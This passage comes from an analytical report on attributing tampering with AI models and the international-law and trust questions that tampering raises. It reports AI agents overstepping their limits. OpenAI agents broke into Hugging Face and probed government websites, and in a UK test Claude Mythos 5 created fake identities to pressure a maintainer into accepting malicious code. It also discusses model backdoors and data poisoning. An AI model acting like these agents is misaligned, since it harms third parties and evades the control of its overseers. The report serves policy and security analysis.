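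An admission by the culprit still needs checking, because the culprit controls the records. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices and states that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it notes. Earlier accounts had assumed that one or two agents took part directly, but the review raised that number to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

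OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. If Hugging Face had kept the breach quiet, OpenAI might have cleaned up its own systems without learning whom its agents had attacked. The case fits Rid and Buchanan's argument that publishing details improves attribution.

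An investigator who assumed that somebody must have ordered the attack would have spent months looking for a sponsor who did not exist.

### Similar tactics without a confession

Outsiders have since tried to trace other agent activity without access to a developer's records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Transluce, examines requests that passed through a Portuguese web archive. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained crude hacking attempts, which seem to have failed.

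Transluce had already attributed similar activity to OpenAI. The Canadian requests went through the same archive in roughly the same period, sought similarly obscure facts and probed for security flaws in a similar way. But Cable and colleagues write, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". Their caution is right for this kind of evidence, because other developers' agents might learn the same tricks and anyone can use a public archive.

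There is more evidence in a related American case, in which agents sent over 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests fitted one question from a public test of AI systems' research skills, which makes an ordinary human hacker unlikely. The tag suggests OpenAI, but an impostor could have added it just as easily. Cable and colleagues say that the purpose of some odd requests is unclear without access to the agents' reasoning.

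Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. Canada's cyber security centre said there was no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. OpenAI's logs could probably show who sent the requests, but the Canadian government would have to rely on the company to search them honestly.

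An incident that July resembled the campaign for Jia Tan. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers. It then created fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

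*Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code*, a blog summary of AISI's findings, reports that the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The maintainer would have seen only unfamiliar accounts pushing bad code. After the XZ backdoor, a patient criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have been a sensible first guess, and no one would have suspected a British government laboratory.

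AISI could identify the culprit because it had run the test. But in a passage that Willison quotes, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry's model starts giving false answers about border incidents. Investigators consider four explanations: a fault, an insider, a hostile state A, and a third party imitating A. They give each a rough initial probability. They then find code on the ministry's network that resembles A's known tools, and estimate how likely they would be to find it under each explanation. Later, an allied intelligence service intercepts a conversation in which A's officers discuss the ministry's model.

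| | Fault | Insider | State A | Imitator of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of finding code like A's | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the code | 2% | 8% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of intercepting such a conversation | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Probability after both | Below 0.1% | 0.5% | 92% | 7% |

To update the probabilities, investigators multiply each starting probability by the chance of finding the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divide by the sum of the four products. For state A, the product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The four products add up to 0.199, so A's probability becomes 0.1/0.199, or about 50%. Investigators then repeat the calculation for the intercept, starting from the new probabilities.

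The code raises the probability that A is responsible from 20% to 50% by nearly ruling out a fault. It also makes A harder to distinguish from an imitator, who would take more care than A to leave such code. A was twice as likely as the imitator before the code was considered and is now only 1.25 times as likely. The intercept provides most of the evidence for telling the two apart, because it is ten times as likely if A is guilty as it is if an imitator is.

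The result depends on how hard the intercept is to fake. If the imitator had a 15% chance of staging it instead of 3%, A's final probability would be 71%. Investigators must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two allied services report the conversation but got it from a single source, treating their reports as independent would wrongly raise A's probability to 99%.

Rid and Buchanan would probably object to this table, because they argue that no routine can calculate attribution and that mathematical abstraction can conceal a lack of insight. No investigator knows that the chance of finding certain code is 0.5 rather than 0.3. The arithmetic is useful for showing which guess a conclusion depends on, but publishing "92%" as if someone had measured it would be misleading. Even if every number were right, about one in 13 accusations made at 92% would be false.

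The method also cannot identify a culprit that nobody has listed, because an explanation given zero probability at the start stays at zero whatever the evidence. The table has no column for an AI agent acting outside its instructions, so it would have omitted Hugging Face's intruder.

### Cheaper forgeries and faster analysis

AI will probably make false flags easier. A language model can write fluent comments in Korean or Russian, rewrite a program to resemble a known group's code, and run several personas at once. The XZ attacker, known as Jia Tan, apparently needed about two and a half years to gain a maintainer's trust. Mythos 5 created its fake identities during a four-day test. Its attempt failed, so it does not show that an agent can do in days what took Jia Tan years, but another attempt would take very little effort.

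AI may also remove clues that nobody bothers to fake, such as signs of a human team's native language, lunch breaks and weekends. An agent can work at any hour and in any language, so these patterns may reflect only its instructions.

Easier forgery weakens attributions based on style far more than those based on sources the forger cannot reach. In the worked example, it matters mainly because more people might attempt it. If the imitator's starting probability doubles to 20%, while the fault falls to 35% and the insider to 25%, then after investigators find the code, the probability is 58% for the imitator and 36% for A. The clue that seemed to favour A now points more strongly to someone imitating A. After the intercept, however, the probability for A is back up to 86%.

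AI also helps analysts. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI helped Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the intrusion. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked malware analysis. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps attackers' data and stolen credentials inside the organisation.

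Running a model locally does not show that its weights are clean. An investigator looking into a possible Chinese operation might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, and a Chinese investigator would have the same problem with an American one. Banerjee's idea of having models from different companies check one another would help if the companies were also in different countries.

So far, AI seems to help most with technical work, such as imitating code for an attacker or taking it apart for an analyst. It helps analysts much less with getting a source inside a foreign ministry. However, agents that run on a hosted model create a new kind of evidence, because the provider may have records of their instructions, their actions and sometimes their reasoning. An attacker can avoid this by running an open-weight model privately, so careful attackers are less likely to leave such records.

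On balance, AI probably weakens public attribution by outsiders, who depend heavily on code and personas. It may weaken attribution by well-equipped states much less, which would widen the gap between what a government knows and what it can persuade others to believe.

### Tracing a change to a model

A set of weights contains few of the kinds of clues that misled analysts in the Olympics case. Much of the remaining evidence is behaviour, such as a tendency to favour state A. This resembles the first clue in the worked example, because an imitator might be even more likely than A to produce it.

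Evidence that is hard to copy, such as access logs, payments, intercepted conversations and human sources, survives better because it was never in the model, so training could not alter it. Narrowing down when the change appeared helps investigators search both access logs and intercepts. An intelligence service can then search one week of stored conversations for talk of an unnamed model, instead of years of them.

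No single party is likely to have all of this evidence, and each has reasons to keep its share private.

| Who holds it | What they can contribute | Why they may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a ministry | The strange answers and the requests that produced them | The requests reveal what it uses the model for |
| Developer | Checkpoints, training data and access logs | Trade secrets, legal liability and embarrassment |
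| Provider of an AI agent used in the attack | The agent's instructions, actions and reasoning | Customers' privacy, and possible blame |
| Hosting and payment companies | Account records and network addresses | Privacy law, or no legal duty to a foreign government |
| Intelligence services | Intercepts and human sources | Publication could expose the source |

Companies do not always disclose what they know about an incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about another group of its agents that had taken over a German site and used it as a message board. Outsiders investigating the site during those weeks would have lacked the evidence most likely to explain what was happening.

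But parties can establish a connection without exchanging everything. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only some credentials, a server name and an account. If an operator suspects that its model was tampered with, it could give the developer the hash of its weights and a few requests that trigger the behaviour, after removing anything secret. The developer could reply with the hash it had released, the checkpoint at which the behaviour first appeared and the accounts that had write access at the time. If the developer is a suspect, outside reviewers would need to examine the original records on its premises, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI.

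## What international law requires of an accusation and a response

A government that wants to accuse a foreign state of altering a model has to connect the person who did it to that state in a way international law recognises, and then identify a rule that the alteration broke. Naming the person does neither, and either step can fail even if the technical investigation was flawless.

### When an act counts as a state's own

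Governments and courts usually start from the 59 articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Commission's yearbook includes them with a long commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of existing law.

The simple case is an intelligence officer editing a foreign ministry's model. Under article 4, whatever a state's organs do in an official capacity is an act of the state, regardless of the official's rank or motives. Under article 7, this holds even if the officer exceeded his orders. The state also can't avoid responsibility by saying that its own law does not class his agency as part of the government.

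A private contractor's conduct is harder to attribute to a state. Article 5 covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. The Commission calls this a narrow category. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. A firm that sells hacking services to a defence ministry probably has no such legal authority, so the victim has to rely on article 8. That article attributes private conduct to a state if the people involved acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests, and the Commission confirms in its commentary that meeting one is enough.

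The instruction, direction or control must concern the wrongful act itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had heavily subsidised the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but that this did not make all their abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, a war crimes tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, but the ICJ kept to its stricter test in 2007. A government that pays a hacking group and supplies its tools is therefore not automatically responsible for every model the group alters. State ownership of an AI company is not enough unless the state used its ownership to bring about the alteration.

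An engineer whom a foreign service recruits and tells to swap a checkpoint fits article 8 quite well. The Commission's commentary describes "auxiliaries" whom officials recruit and send on missions abroad without making them part of the official structure. If the service paid her only for documents and she changed the weights on her own initiative, the change was probably not the state's act, because it went beyond what the service had asked for.

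Proving what a handler told a saboteur can take decades. In 1916 an explosion destroyed American munitions at Black Tom, a depot in New York harbour. The commission that heard the claims against Germany dismissed them in 1930 for lack of proof. It reversed its decision in 1939 after finding that the German side had relied on false evidence.

A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards, under article 11, by adopting it as its own. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. Approval without adoption is not enough, so a government spokesman would not make his state responsible for sabotaging a rival's AI system just by praising the sabotage.

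The articles do not mention AI agents. The most natural approach is to treat an agent as a tool of whoever deployed it. OpenAI is a private company, so on the public evidence its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was not an act of the United States. But AISI is part of the British government, and its test agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. If such an attempt had succeeded and damaged a foreign ministry's systems, Britain could hardly have called it private conduct. Britain could have argued that it broke no rule because nobody intended the damage. The articles contain no general requirement of intent, so the success of that argument would depend on which rule the foreign government invoked.

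### Force and intervention

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. For cyber operations, many lawyers consult the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of international experts produced in 2017 at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. The experts treat a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as force. Altering a model so that a drone fires on its own side could meet that test, but altering a ministry's model so that it gives slanted answers about a border dispute almost certainly would not.

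France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force, and the Netherlands does not rule it out for an operation that causes very serious financial or economic damage. Neither position clearly covers a model that gives bad advice, because the advice does no harm until an official accepts it.

The rule against intervention also covers acts that fall short of force. Under the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment, a prohibited intervention must be coercive and must concern matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy. Persuasion and propaganda are generally lawful because they leave the target free to choose.

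In *“Attacking” Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They summarise their answer on Articles of War, a blog from the US military academy at West Point. They conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack or a use of force, and that in most cases it is not an unlawful intervention either. The United States therefore almost certainly could not plead self-defence, and usually could not justify its operation as a countermeasure. Without either justification, the operation would have to be lawful in itself.

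Corn and Jensen think data poisoning could be lawful. They consider it unlikely to amount to a use of force, and note that no state has called even Stuxnet one. They think whether it is coercive depends on its intended outcome. It may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but a carefully designed operation that merely slows research might not be. They add that international law prohibits neither sabotage nor espionage as such. They say they are not recommending such operations, but in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison adversaries' military AI. That is his personal view, not American policy.

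Their historical examples add little support. One is the doubtful story of the Siberian pipeline explosion, which they treat as fact. Another is Black Tom, for which Germany eventually owed compensation.

The argument is more convincing for model sabotage than for model subversion. A laboratory whose model trains badly has lost time and money, but its government can still choose its own policies. Someone who alters a ministry's model to steer the ministry's decisions intends to control those decisions, which is what Corn and Jensen say matters. In 2022 Britain's attorney general read coercion broadly enough to include depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide freely, which would help the ministry's case. But officials can reject a model's answers, so one could describe slanted answers as covert propaganda. That description becomes less plausible as officials delegate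 more decisions to the model.

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore contrasts data poisoning with traditional sabotage in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Traditional sabotage usually damages a recognisable object at once, whereas poisoned data may do harm years later, spread from military to civilian systems through shared datasets, and be impossible to remove completely. The laws of war would regulate much of this during an armed conflict, but they do not apply to poisoning in peacetime, even if the harm appears once war has begun. White suggests drawing on the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under humanitarian principles in cases treaties do not cover. He concedes that, on the orthodox view, the clause is also part of the law of armed conflict. His proposal is therefore more a case for changing the law than evidence that peacetime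 poisoning already breaks it.

### Is sovereignty a rule of its own?

The strongest reply to Corn and Jensen is that an operation can violate a state's sovereignty without being forceful or coercive. Their summary covers intervention and then concludes without including this point. Corn had addressed it elsewhere in 2017, when he and Robert Taylor argued that sovereignty is a background principle from which specific rules derive, and that breaching it is not unlawful in itself. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, and Liis Vihul replied that courts and governments had long treated such breaches as unlawful.

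Britain took a position close to Corn's in 2018, saying it could not derive from sovereignty an extra prohibition on cyber operations beyond the rule against intervention. Most governments that have published a view disagree, but they draw the line in different places:

- France (2019) treats any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems as a breach of its sovereignty, along with any effects such a state produces on French territory by digital means.
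- The African Union (2024) considers any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful, however small the harm.
- Germany (2021) accepts that sovereignty is a rule but excludes negligible physical effects and minor loss of function.

The Tallinn experts found that a cyber operation could violate sovereignty in two ways. The first is by causing physical damage or loss of function on another state's territory. The experts could not agree whether altering data or planting a backdoor was enough if everything kept working, as it would after a well-hidden change to a model. The second is by interfering with an inherently governmental function, such as collecting taxes or conducting diplomacy, even if this causes no damage. A foreign ministry whose model drafts its diplomatic assessments would have a much stronger case on the second ground than a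 company whose chatbot gives odd answers.

Data poisoning through the open web is the hardest method to bring under existing law. Someone who edits a stored checkpoint has entered a foreign computer system, which is enough for France and the African Union to consider the act unlawful. An attacker can instead publish 250 poisoned documents and wait for a foreign developer to collect them, without entering any system. France could still object to the effects on its territory, but the African Union's rule on unauthorised access would not clearly apply.

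Corn and Jensen are probably right that some operations against foreign AI do not amount to a use of force or a prohibited intervention. But their argument does not show that those operations are lawful, except for governments that share the British view of sovereignty. American officials who rely on this argument would also have to accept that China is allowed to do the same to American data.

### What states have agreed at the UN

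In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace, three of which are directly relevant to altered AI. The General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the norms.

Under the norm on attribution, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. In 2021, a later group added that this information includes the results of consultations between the states concerned. The 2015 report also said that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated.

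Under a second norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. This resembles an older legal duty. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Yugoslavia appears to have laid them, but the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. By analogy, a government that learned that a server on its territory was sending triggers to another country's model, and did nothing, might be responsible for its own inaction. But under the norm states need not monitor all their networks, and governments disagree about whether the older duty binds them in cyberspace.

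Under the supply chain norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the products people rely on, and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A backdoor in a downloadable model is plainly such a function. Because the norms are voluntary, a state that planted a backdoor would break a political commitment but not necessarily a binding rule.

The UN process has since produced more agreement on procedure than on content. A working group of all member states adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. According to IISD, the report recognises a need to secure AI systems and the data used to train them. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean welcomes the consensus but says negotiators watered down meaningful language on putting the norms into practice. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over the discussions in 2026.

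Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) report in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* that some states wanted new norms or a binding treaty, while others wanted to concentrate on existing commitments. States still disagree about how sovereignty, non-intervention, the use of force and the duty to prevent harm apply in practice. A government that accuses another of altering its model therefore cannot cite an agreed UN text that identifies which rule this breaks.

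### Proof, and who has to see it

Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending obligations under a trade agreement, that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a wrong. The Commission's articles do not specify how much proof a state needs first, because they do not cover evidence. The Tallinn experts say only that a government should act as a reasonable one would in the circumstances. The Dutch government adds that the burden of proof grows with the seriousness of the accusation and of the planned response.

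Court judgments are a better guide to what evidence may be insufficient. Britain also alleged that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia in laying the Corfu mines, and the ICJ said the evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge. In a 2003 case, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. The Navy had found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched Iranian stock. The ICJ called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Code shared with a state's known hacking tools would probably be even weaker evidence.

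No general rule requires a government to publish its evidence before it accuses another state or responds. American and British legal officials said so in 2016 and 2018, and the Tallinn experts agreed, though they thought publication could be prudent. This is in tension with the 2015 statement that accusations should be substantiated, but that statement leaves open who should see the evidence. A government could show it in confidence to the accused state or to allies. Even in court, withholding evidence doesn't necessarily defeat a state's case. In the Corfu case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the judges declined to draw conclusions from the refusal.

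### Responding against the wrong state

An honest mistake does not excuse a state that misidentifies the culprit. In a draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If the accused state did nothing wrong, the countermeasures are themselves a breach, so the accuser owes reparation and the accused may take countermeasures in return. At the 92% confidence of the earlier worked example, about one response in 13 would be unlawful.

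The Commission also says that countermeasures must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and must be proportionate and reversible as far as possible. The state taking them may suspend only obligations it owes to the responsible state. Before taking them, the injured state should offer to negotiate and demand that the responsible state comply, though the final articles allow it to take urgent steps to protect its rights. Britain does not accept that it must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation.

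A proportionate response can differ in kind from the wrong it answers. When France refused to let American airlines switch to smaller aircraft in London on flights from the west coast to Paris, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether, and an arbitration tribunal accepted this as proportionate. If someone alters a state's model, the state therefore doesn't have to alter a model in return. Doing so would be a poor choice, because the change might be hard to reverse and other countries may be using copies of the targeted model.

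A safer option is retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, limiting contacts or expelling a diplomat. Because these acts would be lawful without any provocation, they remain lawful if the accusation turns out to be wrong, though they can still damage relations. But governments have to check what they have promised. Stopping voluntary purchases of a foreign company's AI might be retorsion, while excluding it in breach of a trade agreement would need a legal justification.

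Unlike countermeasures, which always require an identified culprit, the plea of necessity is available without one. Under the Commission's article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, provided that doing so does not seriously impair another state's essential interests. Germany and the Netherlands both say this could justify a cyber operation when nobody yet knows who is responsible. Necessity might allow a government to disable a foreign server that was about to trigger dangerous behaviour in a power company's AI system. It would not cover retaliation, or a threat that the company could remove by switching the model off.

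### A ministry's model and an unknown sponsor

Suppose an engineer at a foreign ministry replaces the ministry's AI model with an altered copy that understates the military activity of neighbouring state A. Investigators match her login to her laptop and a door record, and she admits making the swap. They also find that a foreign company paid her €50,000, but she won't say who was behind the payment.

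Whatever the answer, the ministry can suspend the model, restore a clean copy and hand her case to prosecutors. The table shows how the ministry's legal position towards A would change as evidence accumulates.

| What investigators can show | Whose act it is | What the government can do towards A |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer made the swap, and the altered answers favour A | Hers alone, as far as anyone can prove | Ask questions, but countermeasures have no legal basis |
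| The company that paid her is registered in A | Still private | Notify A, and ask it to investigate and stop any further activity |
| One of A's intelligence officers controlled the company and paid her for documents | The recruitment is A's act, but the swap may not be | Expel diplomats or reduce cooperation, while countermeasures over the swap remain risky |
| The officer told her to replace the model | A's act | Demand that A stop and make reparation, then consider countermeasures if the swap broke a rule |

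By itself, the payment shows only that someone valued something the engineer did. The most useful evidence would be a message in which the officer mentions the model, or testimony from the engineer that other records support. A prosecutor who offers her a shorter sentence in return for testimony may help the case against A more than another month of work on the weights would. Her testimony would need checking, since she might name a foreign government to look less blameworthy or to protect her real employer.

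If investigators prove the instruction, the government still has to choose which rule to accuse A of breaking. It cannot claim a use of force if the model only gave misleading answers. It could argue that A intervened unlawfully by trying to influence defence decisions, but it would have to show coercion rather than deception. Its best claim is a violation of sovereignty, since the swap interfered with a ministry's work. Under the British view, that claim would fail and the case would depend on coercion.

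Restoring the clean copy also affects what the government can seek in response. Article 14 distinguishes a continuing breach from a completed one whose effects persist. If A's officers were still sending triggers to the altered model, the government could demand that they stop. Once the ministry has replaced the model and cut off access, there may be nothing left to stop. In that case, countermeasures, which cannot lawfully serve as punishment, could aim only at reparation, such as payment for the investigation and repairs.

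The government has little legal reason to hurry. In 1989 Nauru brought a claim against Australia over its administration of the island before independence in 1968, and the ICJ rejected the argument that the claim came too late. The judges added that the delay must not prejudice Australia in establishing the facts. If the government waits for better evidence, it should therefore tell A early that it may bring a claim, and preserve the altered model, the logs and the engineer's devices so that a court could examine them.

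## What suspected tampering does to trust between states

A legal claim can wait for years, as Nauru's did, but in a crisis a government may have only hours to decide whether a strange result from an AI system is a fault or an attack. Its view will depend partly on what it already believes about its rivals. States and companies that have made accusations so far have given outsiders little evidence to check.

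### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to control or track a chip remotely) in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents but published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

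Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added that building in a "kill switch" would be dangerous because hackers could use it too.

China's suspicion had some basis in American policy, but no public evidence about the H20 supported it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required location checks on exported chips. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were not chip backdoors, but a Chinese official who read the report could reasonably have wondered whether American officials had hidden anything else in the shipments.

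China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the reason for China's low orders of a later Nvidia chip, the H200. Either distrust or industrial policy could explain low orders, so they are poor evidence of what Beijing believes about the hardware.

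Nvidia can't prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function, but a buyer can test narrower claims. If the servers have no outside connection, nobody can send them a shutdown command over the internet, though a chip designed to fail on a certain date would not need a command.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model on its own machines, so filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the surrounding text and ran each combination five times. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was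 for an industrial control system in Tibet.

Each variation produced 250 answers. If the true rate were 19%, a result as high as 27.2% would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. But with 120 other variations, there would be a roughly 10% chance that at least one scored that high even if the words had no effect. A consistent rise across many sensitive subjects is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

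Even if the effect is real, it does not show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested a side effect of training it to follow the Chinese government's political line. The model might have learned to associate certain words with things it should treat badly. Alternatively, the training data may have contained poor code near those words.

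DeepSeek has also published the base model from which it trained R1, so anyone could compare the two on suitable coding tasks. The gap would probably come from pre-training if the base model showed it too, and from later training if only R1 did. Neither result would show what the trainers intended. DeepSeek did not reply when the Washington Post asked about earlier results from the same research.

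### The French refrigerators

On 11 October 2026, hackers overrode the temperature controls on commercial refrigerators across France. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters report, says that 700 sites were targeted and at least 15 fires broke out. On 9 November, French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit that they tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and published the names and photographs of three alleged associates.

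The agencies said they had linked the unit to the attack through its digital infrastructure, its pattern of earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. The infrastructure is probably the hardest of these clues to fake. Reuters could not establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. This strengthens the case only if Microsoft had its own evidence. Iran's foreign ministry called the allegations baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

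Three days after France's announcement, Bessent said of the attack, "That was a Chinese model," according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cited Bloomberg. He also said that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the newspaper that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence and that Washington could use the claim as a pretext for holding back China's AI industry. The Global Times has an obvious interest in the dispute, but it is right about the missing evidence. The UN's experts said in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations.

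France and Bessent could both be right, because Iranian hackers could have run a downloadable Chinese model on their own machines. But the hackers may not have needed AI at all. Security experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated firmware. Investigators would need something like a seized computer or a provider's records of the hackers' requests to show that they used a particular model. Even proof that they used a Chinese model would not implicate the Chinese government, just as Hugging Face's use of one to investigate a break-in by American models did not suggest that Beijing was involved.

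France responded by summoning Iran's ambassador and threatening further EU sanctions, and Paris prosecutors sought arrest warrants. The United States has been more guarded about similar failures that summer in shops on its military bases. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon has not said publicly whether they were cyberattacks.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An AI system can also cause a crisis when nobody has tampered with it. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence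 report. US forces planned to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air before officials realised the report was false.

CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon has issued a statement. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the report almost started "World War III", which goes further than CNN's source, who said it had "almost started a war". A boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. But the operation took place during the US war with Iran, when officials were predisposed to believe in a nuclear shipment, and the report's polished format may have made a chatbot's guess look like an assessment people had checked.

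CNN's later article, which Scripps News carries, cites the incident as an example of unreliable AI and does not suggest that anyone had altered the chatbot. But an altered model could have given the same answer. To find out, investigators would need the analyst's exact question, the documents the chatbot used, and the version of the model and its system prompt. They could then ask that model and a trusted copy the same question 100 times each. If one made the error 30 times and the other 28 times, an ordinary weakness would be the better explanation. CNN could not even establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

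If American forces had boarded the ship, Washington's honest explanation would have been that a chatbot had made a mistake. Beijing would have had little reason to believe it. Washington would have been reluctant to share the records that could support the explanation, because they would also reveal what the United States had intercepted.

### What crisis exercises show

*Infinite Potential* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" in which players act as senior US national security officials while AI-driven cyberattacks damage infrastructure. They have to advise the president without knowing whether a foreign state, some other group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on which of these they suspected. Military threats might influence a foreign government but would not help stop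 an AI agent that nobody controls. RAND recommends preparing to analyse AI incidents quickly, keep infrastructure running and communicate with other governments.

A larger exercise tested how leaders respond when they suspect tampering. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players worked in teams to handle a fictional crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team knew of a weakness in its own nuclear command network and whether it had secret access to its opponent's. Fear of losing control of their weapons through such a weakness did not create immediate pressure for teams to use them first. Teams with secret access were the greater danger, because overconfidence in that access encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

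Knowing about a weakness had a slower effect. It encouraged some players to automate decisions or delegate them in advance, so that they could still respond if their network was disrupted. If governments react to suspected AI tampering in the same way, they may give machines or junior commanders more authority just when they have the most reason to distrust the machines.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies over several years of fictional progress. Players often reached agreements, but these proved fragile, and security breaches and sudden crises could change the course of a game. These conclusions come from the observations of the people who ran the sessions, rather than from a controlled comparison like the one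 Schneider and colleagues conducted.

All three exercises were simulations in which participants did not risk a real war or their careers, so the results are more useful for finding options that officials have overlooked than for estimating how often a real incident would escalate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

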